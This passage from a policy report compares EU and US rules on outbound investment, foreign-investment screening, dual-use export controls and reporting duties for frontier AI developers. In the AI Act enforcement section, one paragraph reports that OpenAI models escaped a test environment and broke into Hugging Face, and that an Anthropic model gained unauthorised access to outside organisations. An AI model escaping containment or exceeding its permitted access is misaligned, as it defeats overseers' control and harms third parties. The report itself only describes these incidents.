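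The Commission did not follow the EU's own method when it removed biotechnology from a review meant to produce evidence, while it was still waiting to use the results of the risk assessments. If it had kept biotechnology in for a year and found few worrying deals, it would have had a good argument for excluding the sector from any later rule.

The Commission kept AI models trained on biological data in the review, with no minimum for training compute. The review covers a European investment in a foreign start-up with a small generative model for designing proteins, but not one in a company that modifies viruses by conventional laboratory methods. This partly supports the common reading of 2023 and 2024, because biology remained a concern when combined with AI. But on outbound investment, the EU did no more than ask for information about AI, and it asked for almost none about biotechnology.

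### Reports and later decisions

Member states submitted their interim reports in July 2025, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Neither those reports nor the full ones due on 30 June 2026 appear to be public, so it is unknown how many deals governments reviewed or whether they found any that had leaked technology. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb had predicted in *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments* that no further decision would come before the second half of 2026.

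The European Commission reviewed its whole approach in *Strengthening EU economic security*, published on 3 December 2025. The communication is more forceful than the 2023 strategy. In it, the Commission calls for the EU to use its powers proactively, and for governments and industry to accept some economic costs in return for security. It also promises an evaluation of the export control regulation, a trial scheme to find start-ups at risk of hostile foreign takeovers, and an information hub on economic security. For outbound investment, however, the Commission only lists the Recommendation among the EU's existing tools.

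Biotechnology is less prominent in the communication than it was in 2023. The examples given for the six priority areas are mainstream chips, electric cars, drones, quantum technology, border scanners and solar inverters. The communication mentions pharmaceuticals because Europe depends on too few suppliers, and DNA sequencing machines because foreigners might obtain sensitive data through them. Both concerns are about what Europe buys, and the communication does not mention engineered pathogens, which concerned the Commission in October 2023.

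China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 help explain the shift. They made dependence on Chinese supplies an immediate problem for European factories, whereas the leakage of technology through investment remained hard to demonstrate. *EU trade chief wants a new tool to break Europe's dependence* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner who had signed the outbound Recommendation, called for a new instrument to make industry rely less on single suppliers. The Commission planned to present it on 9 December 2026 as part of a larger package. *EU Targets China Dependencies With New Trade and Economic Security Package* (China Money Network, 2026), which summarises a Euronews article, lists the package's subjects as supply chains, economic coercion, connected vehicles and intellectual property, but not outbound investment. The package would let the Commission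 respond to dangerous dependence with tariffs, quotas and export restrictions.

### The EU review and the US rule

| | EU Recommendation of 2025 | US rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None. Member states may decline to follow it | Binding on US investors, with fines and prison for violations |
| Countries covered | All countries outside the EU | China, including Hong Kong and Macau |
| Consequence for the investor | Possible questions from a national authority | A ban on some deals and a duty to report others |

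A recommendation is not binding under the EU treaties, so the Commission cannot take a government to court for ignoring this one. A member state that wants to compel investors to answer needs a legal basis in national law. An EU-wide rule would be difficult to adopt. Investment policy is still mainly a national matter, as Dechert notes, and the treaties protect the movement of capital to and from the rest of the world. A measure that reverses this freedom can require the consent of all 27 governments, although the Commission might try to rely on its trade powers, which require only a qualified majority.

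The EU names no target country, which spares it a confrontation with China and makes it harder to hide a deal by routing it through Singapore. Cleary Gottlieb points out that member states may still concentrate on countries with a higher risk profile. But each government can set its own priorities, so a company may face questions in one member state about a deal that another would ignore. The Commission asked governments to coordinate their risk profiles for this reason.

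For investors, US and EU rules differ most after the authorities find a problem. Suppose a Dutch venture fund and an American one each want a stake in a Beijing company that has trained a general model with 2 × 10^25 operations. US rules prohibit the American fund from investing, but the Dutch fund may complete the deal and faces at most a request for information under the Recommendation. If the Dutch authorities conclude that the deal is dangerous, they need another legal power to act, such as export licensing for controlled know-how. They may have no such power if the fund is providing only money and business contacts.

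The EU review is broader than the American rule in one respect. The American rule excludes technology licences, but the EU review covers transfers of patents or know-how that a foreign business needs to operate, even if the European company takes no shares. If the Commission turned the Recommendation into a binding rule with the same definition, the EU could control deals that the United States does not.

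### Are reviews without powers enough?

The European Policy Centre's *Economic security tools*, from a think tank in Brussels, argues that the EU's defences have a gap because investors can pass on skills and techniques without exporting anything. Those who want stronger powers can add that once European engineers have taught a foreign partner how to make a component, no later decision can undo it. Member states were still due to be reporting on deals three years after the strategy appeared, and many of those deals will have been completed long before then. Investors with something to hide are also the least likely to report voluntarily, so voluntary reporting works worst for the deals governments most need to know about.

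The main argument for delaying restrictions is the lack of data. The Commission does not know how common harmful outbound investments are, and the European Policy Centre itself leaves open whether there is a problem. About 70% of the capital in the Commission's figures went to two friendly countries, and export controls already cover the transfer of listed technology. A ban written without better evidence could stop useful investments, and businesses could reasonably call it disproportionate.

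This is a strong argument against a ban, but it applies poorly to compulsory reporting, which stops no deals. The burden would probably be small, since the US Treasury received only about 100 notices in 21 months, even with its much lower compute threshold. A similar duty in Europe, with a lower threshold for AI and a short list of activities in biotechnology, would have given the Commission more information than a voluntary review can, including the evidence that opponents of a ban are asking for. *EU Commission's New Outbound Investment Recommendation*, on the Wolters Kluwer legal blog, suggests that the Recommendation may be a step towards a regulation. If so, the Commission will have to write that regulation without a systematic record of European investment in foreign biotechnology.

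## EU screening of foreign buyers and control of exports

The EU has passed a binding law on foreign investment in Europe, but it only asks member states to review European investment abroad. From 17 January 2028, buyers from outside the EU will need a government's approval before they take a significant stake in a European company that works on semiconductors, quantum technology or certain kinds of AI. The Commission wanted the same rule for biotechnology, but the final law leaves that decision to each member state.

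After 2022, the EU could add new biological items to its export control list more easily than AI hardware, because Russia was blocking most additions for chips and quantum computers.

### The cooperation system of 2019

Under Regulation 2019/452, which has applied since October 2020, a member state that screens a foreign purchase of a company informs the Commission and the other member states. Other member states can comment if they see a threat to their own security, and the Commission can issue an opinion. The target company's home country must give these views "due consideration", but it makes the decision. The regulation lists AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnologies among the technologies that governments may take into account.

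The EU's screening regulation did not require member states to screen foreign investment. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), 14 countries, including the United Kingdom, had a screening law in September 2017, and eight more had adopted one by June 2023. Even so, 22.7% of foreign acquisitions took place in member states without a fully working system. The EU's Court of Auditors estimated that these states held about 42% of the total stock of foreign direct investment. Governments and the Commission had jointly reviewed more than 1,100 deals, but a country without a screening law had no power to act on a warning.

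The old regulation also did not cover foreign buyers that used a subsidiary inside the EU. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary could not block the purchase of a gravel quarry by a Hungarian company whose ultimate parent was in Bermuda. Some countries also let buyers complete a deal before the review ended, so the buyer might already have seen the company's secrets by then.

The number of countries without a screening law fell quickly. By mid-2025, 25 of the 27 member states had one, most recently Greece, according to A&O Shearman's *Further progress towards a revised EU FDI Regulation*. The main issue left to settle was which sectors every country had to screen.

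### Biotechnology in the proposal of January 2024

The Commission proposed that buyers should need prior authorisation for two groups of companies: those that take part in certain EU programmes, including the research fund Horizon Europe, and those active in any field listed in the proposal's Annex II. The annex included critical medicines and all ten critical technologies from the Commission's list of October 2023. Biotechnologies were among the ten, with the same four broad categories as in the October list, from genetic modification to synthetic biology.

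The requirement was very broad, because a company counted as active in a field if it owned, used, produced or supplied the technology. It would have covered a seed company that uses gene editing or a manufacturer that makes insulin with genetically modified microbes. A Horizon Europe grant alone could have brought a biotechnology start-up under the rule.

In January 2024, the Commission proposed a binding rule for biotechnology on the same terms as for AI and chips. This is evidence that regulators wanted more than information about biotechnology, contrary to the common view.

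### How biotechnology dropped out of the compulsory list

The European Parliament's *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2025), adopted on 8 May, added media companies, election systems, transport industries and large farms to Annex II. It left the biotechnology entry unchanged and narrowed only the AI entry, replacing data analytics, computer vision and other broad terms with the conditions for generative AI that the Commission had used for outbound investment four months earlier. Those conditions also cover models trained largely on biological data.

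The governments wanted a much shorter list. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) limited compulsory authorisation to companies that deal in listed dual-use or military items. Chips, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology stayed in an annex of important technology areas, but they would no longer have made approval compulsory. Agence Europe's *Member States want to keep control of foreign investment screening process* reports that the governments did not want investors to think Europe was closing. They treated all four technologies alike, so they had no particular objection to biotechnology.

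Negotiators reached a deal in December 2025. The compulsory list again included semiconductors, quantum technologies and some AI, which Clifford Chance's *Revision of the EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2025) calls "hyper-critical technologies". The deal kept the governments' position on biotechnology.

| Text | Semiconductors and quantum | AI | Biotechnologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, January 2024 | Authorisation | Authorisation, broad definition | Authorisation |
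| Parliament, May 2025 | Authorisation | Authorisation, including generative AI trained on biological data | Authorisation |
| Council, June 2025 | Listed, but no authorisation | Parliament's definition, but no authorisation | Listed, but no authorisation |
| Final regulation, June 2026 | Authorisation | Authorisation for some general-purpose AI | A factor in assessing risk |

The final regulation also leaves out AI models trained on biological data, which both Parliament and the Council had named in their annexes. The EU therefore asks member states to review a European investment in a foreign start-up that designs proteins with generative AI, but does not require a foreign buyer to get their approval before purchasing a similar start-up in Europe. On the common reading, the binding rule would instead cover AI used in biology.

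### The regulation of 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force on 16 July 2026. Every member state must have a screening law that complies with it by 17 January 2028, when the 2019 regulation expires. Besides the technologies, compulsory screening covers dual-use and military items, strategic raw materials, election systems, major financial institutions, and energy, transport and digital companies that a government considers critical.

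The regulation puts technologies in two annexes with very different effects:

| | Annex I | Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Semiconductors, quantum technologies, certain AI | Biotechnologies and eight other areas, such as energy, robotics and advanced materials |
| Effect on a purchase | The buyer must get approval before completing it | If a government screens the purchase, it considers the effect on the technology |
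| Who can change the list | Parliament and the Council, by passing a new law | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

The Commission can therefore add a new biological technique to Annex III fairly quickly, but it cannot move biotechnology into Annex I. By January 2031 it must review the compulsory list and consider adding makers of critical medicines. The regulation does not require it to consider adding biotechnology, which suggests that lawmakers worried more about medicine shortages than about the misuse of biology.

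The rules apply to buyers from all non-EU countries, so an American or Swiss company must file in the same way as a Chinese one. They also cover purchases through EU subsidiaries controlled from abroad. They do not cover purely financial stakes that bring no influence over the company. A foreign company that builds a new factory or laboratory needs approval only if national law requires it.

### Which AI companies are covered

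Annex I covers two groups of AI technologies. One is general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application". The other is general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's class for the most capable models, and systems based on those. The buyer needs approval if the target develops or researches such technology.

This scope is narrower than that of the 2024 proposal, which would have included ordinary data analytics. It excludes a company that trains a small model to read X-rays. It also excludes the developer of a specialised protein-design model, however capable, unless the developer's work involves listed dual-use items.

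But the definition may be broader than it looks. Read literally, it would include a Lisbon start-up that builds a customer service assistant on a leading American model, because the start-up is developing a system based on a model with systemic risk. A foreign buyer would need approval to acquire the start-up even though it has trained no model. Authorities could avoid this result because Annex I covers only technology "specifically related" to such systems, but they would have to agree on what that means. The word "suitable" is also vague, since an army could adapt almost any good language model to write reports or plan supplies. Unless the Commission and governments publish guidance before 2028, cautious buyers will probably file for approval of many harmless deals.

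### A purchase that needs approval

For example, a fund owned by the government of Singapore might want to buy 30% of a Paris company and take two seats on its board. The company has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations, above the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The fund would have to apply to the French authorities before completing the purchase, because it counts as a foreign investor and the board seats would give it influence over the company. It would still have to apply if it bought the stake through a subsidiary in Luxembourg.

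France has 45 calendar days for its first review. Because a foreign government controls the buyer, France also has to notify the other member states and the Commission within 15 days. If it uses all of that time, the deadlines run as follows:

| Days after filing | Latest date for |
|---|---|
| 15 | France to notify the others |
| 30 | Other member states to announce that they will comment |
| 35 | Their comments, and the Commission's announcement that it will give an opinion |
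| 45 | The Commission's opinion, and the end of France's first review |

The schedule just fits if nobody asks for more information. If somebody does, France must normally wait for the resulting comments or opinion before it decides. It may also need to open an in-depth investigation, for which the regulation sets no time limit.

France could approve the purchase outright or on conditions, such as denying the fund's directors access to the model's weights and training methods. It may prohibit the purchase only if no milder measure would address the risk. If the Commission or another member state has objected, France must meet them on request and explain its decision, but they cannot overrule it. If the fund buys the stake without applying, France can fine it, and can review and undo the deal for at least two years.

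### A purchase that does not

Suppose the same fund buys all of a synthetic biology company in a member state whose screening law goes no further than the EU minimum. The company redesigns microbes for industrial customers. None of its products or technology is on the dual-use list, and it fits none of the other categories for which screening is compulsory. The fund can complete the purchase without notifying the screening authority.

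A government considers Annex III only when it is already screening a deal, so the annex does not bring unscreened deals under review. Another member state or the Commission could still raise concerns about such a deal for up to 15 months after the purchase. The host government would have to reply, and explain itself at a meeting if asked. But if its law does not cover synthetic biology, it has no power to act on those concerns.

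A company comes under the compulsory rules if it develops or produces genetically modified organisms that contain genes specific to a virus on the EU's dual-use list, or certain genetic material from dangerous bacteria. The rules also cover companies that make larger fermenters or certain machines for assembling DNA. The law therefore covers much of the biotechnology that most obviously relates to weapons, but not general skills in redesigning organisms, which a buyer could later apply to items on the list.

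Member states may go further. In April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, France added biotechnologies to the technologies covered by its own screening law. A non-EU buyer needs approval to acquire more than 25% of the voting rights in a French company that does biotechnology research for a sensitive sector such as public health. If the synthetic biology company were French and worked on vaccines, the fund would have to apply for approval before buying it.

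Leaving biotechnology to national law has some advantages. Young biotechnology companies depend heavily on foreign investors and buyers, most of whom want to sell medicines. The Commission's original wording would have required governments to review hundreds of such deals to find a few worrying ones. But buyers can use countries with weak screening as a gateway into the single market, as the regulation's preamble notes, and this risk applies to synthetic biology as well as chips. A short list of sensitive activities, such as work to alter how viruses infect cells, would have been better than the Commission's four broad categories or no compulsory category.

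### How the EU controls exports

Exporters in all 27 member states follow the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 (Regulation 2021/821). Its Annex I lists the goods, software and technology that need a licence to leave the EU. National authorities, such as BAFA in Germany, issue the licences. The regulation also has a catch-all control, which covers unlisted items that may be intended for weapons programmes or, in countries under an arms embargo, for military uses.

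EU export law can treat biological equipment and pathogens differently. A German company that sells a 100-litre fermenter to India needs a licence for that sale, because the EU control list covers fermenters of 20 litres or more that can be sterilised without being taken apart. If it sells the fermenter to Japan, it can use a general licence that the EU has already issued for close partners. A laboratory cannot use that general licence to send a listed virus, even to the United States. In this respect, the EU controls pathogens more strictly than most advanced electronics.

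The Commission usually updates the list once a year, but by law it can add only items that member states have committed to control in international groups. The most important group for electronics is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, including Russia, and decides by consensus. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked most new controls, including those that Western governments wanted on quantum computers and chip-making tools.

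This deadlock largely did not affect biology, because Russia does not belong to the Australia Group, which agrees the lists of pathogens and biological equipment. The group continued to work normally, and in 2022 its members agreed to control several more toxins from marine organisms. The EU could copy decisions like this into its own list while its controls on chips fell behind. The lack of new European export controls on biotechnology in these years therefore does not mean that governments had neglected the field, since the existing system still worked for biology. Governments did have to find another way to control chips and quantum technology.

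### National lists

EU export rules let a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used this provision for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government had blocked it from shipping any to China since 2019. A Dutch rule that took effect on 1 September 2023 extended controls to the best machines of the previous generation and some equipment for depositing thin layers of material.

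The Dutch threshold depends on overlay, which measures how precisely a machine places one layer of a circuit on top of another. At first, machines needed a licence if their overlay error was 1.5 nanometres or less. This covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models but not the slightly less precise 1970i and 1980i. The United States then restricted sales of those two models to advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government raised the limit to 2.4 nanometres, so that ASML would apply for these licences to the Dutch government instead of the US government.

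ASML's sales to China initially rose despite the controls, from about €3 billion in 2022 to about €10 billion in 2024. The Dutch rule limited the quality of the machines China could buy but not the number, and Chinese chipmakers bought machines that were still allowed and took delivery of earlier orders.

Spain adopted a national list in May 2023 and France in February 2024, both covering quantum computers and technology for advanced chips. Several countries, including Spain, France, the United Kingdom and Canada, set the same unusual threshold, requiring an export licence for quantum computers with at least 34 qubits, their basic units, and a low enough error rate. Because the numbers are identical, the governments seem to have agreed on them privately after failing to do so in the Wassenaar Arrangement. None of the Dutch, Spanish or French lists was about biotechnology.

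A buyer that cannot get a licence for a product on Spain's national list may find a similar one in a member state with no list. The Dual-Use Regulation partly deals with this by letting other governments require a licence for an item on a published national list, but they don't have to.

### The white paper and the list of 2025

The Commission published its White Paper on Export Controls on 24 January 2024, the same day as the screening proposal. An accompanying communication from the European Commission gives its purpose as "fostering further discussions within the EU", and the white paper itself imposed no duties. It made four main suggestions:

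- The EU should adopt common controls on items that would have joined the international lists if certain members had not blocked them.
- Senior officials from the member states and the Commission should meet to coordinate policy.
- Governments should consult each other before they adopt national lists.
- The Commission should evaluate the Dual-Use Regulation in 2025, earlier than planned.

The Commission turned the idea about national lists into a non-binding recommendation in April 2025. In September 2025 it adopted common controls in its annual update of the EU list, which took effect on 15 November. The update added quantum computers and the cooling equipment and electronics they need, several kinds of chip-making and inspection equipment, some advanced computing chips, and machines for 3D printing. Russia had kept many of these items off the Wassenaar list. Companies throughout the EU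 now need a licence to export the same quantum computers.

The main biotechnology addition was peptide synthesisers, machines that automatically join amino acids into short chains. Drug companies use them to make medicines, but some toxins, such as those of cone snails, are also peptides. This control came through the Australia Group in the usual way. The update did not add AI models, general or biological.

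### Common control or national responsibility

One argument for common EU export controls is that goods move freely between member states, so the weakest national list can undermine the others. Small countries may lack the engineers to judge whether a quantum component is dangerous. A government that acts alone is also more exposed to pressure from other powers. The Dutch government negotiated with the United States over ASML, and any Chinese retaliation would have fallen mainly on the Netherlands. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for shipments to China, reportedly after an American request. The United States and China would find it harder to influence a decision made by the whole EU.

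The objection to EU-level control is that the treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments hold the intelligence on which licence decisions depend, and many don't want to share it with 26 others. They also have different interests in China and different defence industries. National action can also be faster. The Dutch rule took effect two years before the EU adopted similar controls, and if the Netherlands had had to wait for the other members, it would have gone on selling the machines.

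Governments made the same objection to stronger powers over foreign purchases. Parliament wanted the Commission to have the final say when member states disagreed. The Council's position limited the Commission's role, according to Cleary Trade Watch, and MLex's *Tighter EU foreign-investment screening rules agreed by national governments* (2025) reports that final decisions would stay with national authorities. The governments won on this point, and the Commission can still only give opinions.

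The objection is much stronger against common decisions than against common lists. Governments may need secret intelligence to judge whether a particular Chinese buyer has links to the army, but they do not need it to decide whether a quantum computer with 34 qubits should require a licence. The 2025 update showed that governments can agree on a common list and still decide each application themselves. The same arrangement would work for purchases of synthetic biology companies, for which the EU has left both the list and the decisions to its member states.

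## Reporting duties for developers of large AI models

A company under a reporting duty can train an AI model without permission, but it has to tell the government what it is doing. Its reports give officials early warning of a powerful model and explain how the company tests and protects it. The United States created such a duty in October 2023 and dropped it less than fifteen months later. The EU included one in its AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

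### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023).

The first group was companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that suits many tasks and is, or could easily become, good at tasks that seriously threaten security. These tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from reaching these abilities.

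To apply this definition, the order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, and a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report on:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were guarding them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm, and what the company did in response.

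Until the government wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The order did not require these tests, so how much a company had to report depended on how much testing it had chosen to do.

The second group, owners of large computing clusters, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The requirement applied to clusters in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations a second and had links of more than 100 gigabits a second between machines. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips calculating at 16-bit precision. Such a cluster could in theory perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, but would need about five weeks at a third of its maximum speed, which is more realistic.

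BIS met the deadline by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models.

### The BIS proposal of September 2024

BIS then proposed making the reports regular, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations under US law (including universities), and anyone in the United States. They would have had to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters above 10^20 operations a second, whether current or planned for the next six months.

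BIS raised the link speed for clusters to 300 gigabits a second. It also dropped the condition that the machines stand in one data centre, so the rule could have covered a cluster spread over several buildings. It did not specify a bit length, which could have determined whether a cluster crossed the threshold. In September 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had completed a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Those chips could theoretically perform 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits, just under the threshold, and twice as many at 8 bits. BIS referred to the "theoretical maximum", so the higher figure would probably have counted.

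Suppose a company had planned to begin a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September 2025. Its calendar would have looked like this:

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Notifies BIS by email of its plans up to 15 October |
| Within 30 days of receiving BIS's questions | Answers them |
| Within 14 days, if BIS finds a filing incomplete | Corrects it |
| Within 7 days, if BIS wants something clarified | Replies, or asks for more time |
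| 15 July, 15 October, 15 January and so on | Reports again, or confirms that it has nothing to report |

Under the proposal, the company could have stopped filing after seven confirmations in a row. BIS's questions would have covered the same subjects as the order, plus anything else about the model's safety or risks to national security. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential. The proposal gave it no power to delay or forbid the training run.

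BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies, all large technology companies, exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. The low end of the estimate was zero because the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open model of that summer, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold.

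### Why the government used the Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to collect information to study whether American industry can supply the national defence.

BIS justified the reporting duties mainly by the needs of military supply. It argued that manufacturers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the largest models to stay competitive. It said the government had to know who was making those models, whether they were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could sabotage them. BIS turned only at the end to the danger that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models, for example to make biological weapons. It said the defence industry had to prepare for this, so the government needed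 the developers' test results.

Republican politicians and free-market groups objected that Biden had stretched a Korean War law about supplies into a general power to supervise software. The last step of BIS's argument gives them some support. Testing whether a chatbot can help a terrorist is about public safety and has little to do with whether factories can fill the army's orders. BIS's usual industry surveys cover employment, finances and supply chains, and they don't recur every quarter indefinitely, as the AI reports would.

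The law is broadly worded, however. It lets the President collect information he considers "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, and BIS has long used it for compulsory surveys. The January 2024 survey was probably lawful. The legality of a permanent reporting duty was more doubtful, but no court ruled on it. The law's penalties were also too weak to enforce reporting. A company that deliberately refused to answer risked a fine of $10,000, though the person responsible could go to prison for up to a year.

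### Reports on foreign customers of cloud companies

The reporting duty on developers did not apply to foreign companies that rented American computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), proposed on 29 January, would have required cloud companies to report on these customers.

One of the proposal's two ideas, identity checks on foreign customers, dated back to an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order was aimed at hackers who rent American servers for an attack and then move on. The proposal would have required cloud companies to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email, telephone number and IP addresses, and to check the identity of foreign customers and of foreigners who owned at least 25% of a customer.

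Biden's order added a requirement to report AI training. According to the rule text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a cloud company would have had 15 days to report that a foreign customer was training, or could train, a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The report had to give the customer's identity, the estimated compute, the start and end dates, the type of chip and any theft of model weights in the past four years. The order's provisional threshold, again 10^26 operations, was to apply until BIS set a technical threshold.

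The proposal named no country of concern, so the same reporting rules would have applied to a laboratory in Paris as to one in Beijing. An American cloud company that bought a stake in a foreign AI developer and paid partly in computing credits would have had to report the deal if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits for such a model. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to report to their supplier, which would have had to cut off any that persistently refused.

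Unlike the duty on developers, this one rested on the emergency powers law of 1977, which carries much heavier penalties. It did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. When BIS first asked for comments in 2021, some companies warned that skilled hackers would get past identity checks and that honest foreign customers would switch to foreign suppliers. The second warning also applies to AI training, though few foreign suppliers could have offered a cluster large enough for 10^26 operations.

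### What became of the American duties

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS had not finalised either proposal by then, and it does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn either since. AGORA, a database of AI laws run from Georgetown University, lists both as proposed. The January 2024 survey was the only report that AI developers had to make to the federal government under the order. xAI's Grok 3, the first public model thought to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025, a month after the revocation.

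The identity checks could still return, because they are based on an order that Trump himself issued in 2021. So far the administration has preferred to require licences, as in its November 2026 rule on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

As of December 2026, federal reporting is voluntary. Under an order that Trump signed in June, the government can designate "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order does not require developers to get a license. The compulsory duties come from the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, adopted the threshold of 10^26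 operations and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to counter state AI rules, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Several bills in Congress would regulate the largest models nationally, but none has become law.

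### The AI Act's models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Such a model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Developers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. The Act classifies the most capable models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and applies stricter rules to them.

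The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that level based on its size, training data, test results and number of users.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing needs long in advance, so the two weeks can begin before training does. For example, a Paris company that commits to a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of that commitment. The company may argue that its model is much weaker than would be expected from the compute used, and the Commission then decides whether to accept that argument.

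Once a model is in the class, its developer must:

- test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce risks on a European scale
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The EU's duties go well beyond the American ones. Biden's order required companies to report the results of any tests they had run, while the EU requires developers to run tests and act on the results. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a model.

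### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have two extra years to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes powers to demand documents, gain access to models for testing and require corrections. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) points out that a company can be liable just for refusing an information request, wherever its headquarters are.

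The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

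Two incidents that summer made the requests urgent. During security tests, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). Euractiv, however, reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

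Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports doubts about how far the powers extend. The Act regulates companies that put models on the European market, but it is less clear what they owe the Commission while a model is still in internal testing. An answer may come soon, as the Commission is preparing formal cases against both companies and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

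The Commission may not have enough staff for many such cases. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that it set up an enforcement team of 38 in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The American and European duties compared

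| | US order and BIS proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for general models | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Who reports | American developers and cluster owners | Developers of any nationality that offer the model in the EU |
| First report | Next quarterly date, for plans up to six months ahead | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will |
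| Duty to test the model | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $10,000 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| December 2026 | Order revoked, proposal never finalised | In force and enforceable |

In 2024, Llama 3.1's training compute was nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 operations but well below the American one. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold.

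The American duty ended because Biden had created it by executive order, which the next president could revoke on his own. To repeal the European duty, the Commission would have to propose a new law, and both the Parliament and the member states would have to approve it. The "AI Omnibus" of 2026 delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI but did not change the enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The legislative process that makes the European duty harder to repeal also made it slower to introduce. BIS sent out its survey within three months of Biden's order, while the EU took more than three years to pass the Act and needed two more before it could enforce these duties.

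The main US measure on general AI models in 2023 was a way to gather information, much like what the government is commonly thought to have done for biotechnology. The US side of the comparison therefore also counts against the common reading of the period.

### Is training compute a good measure?

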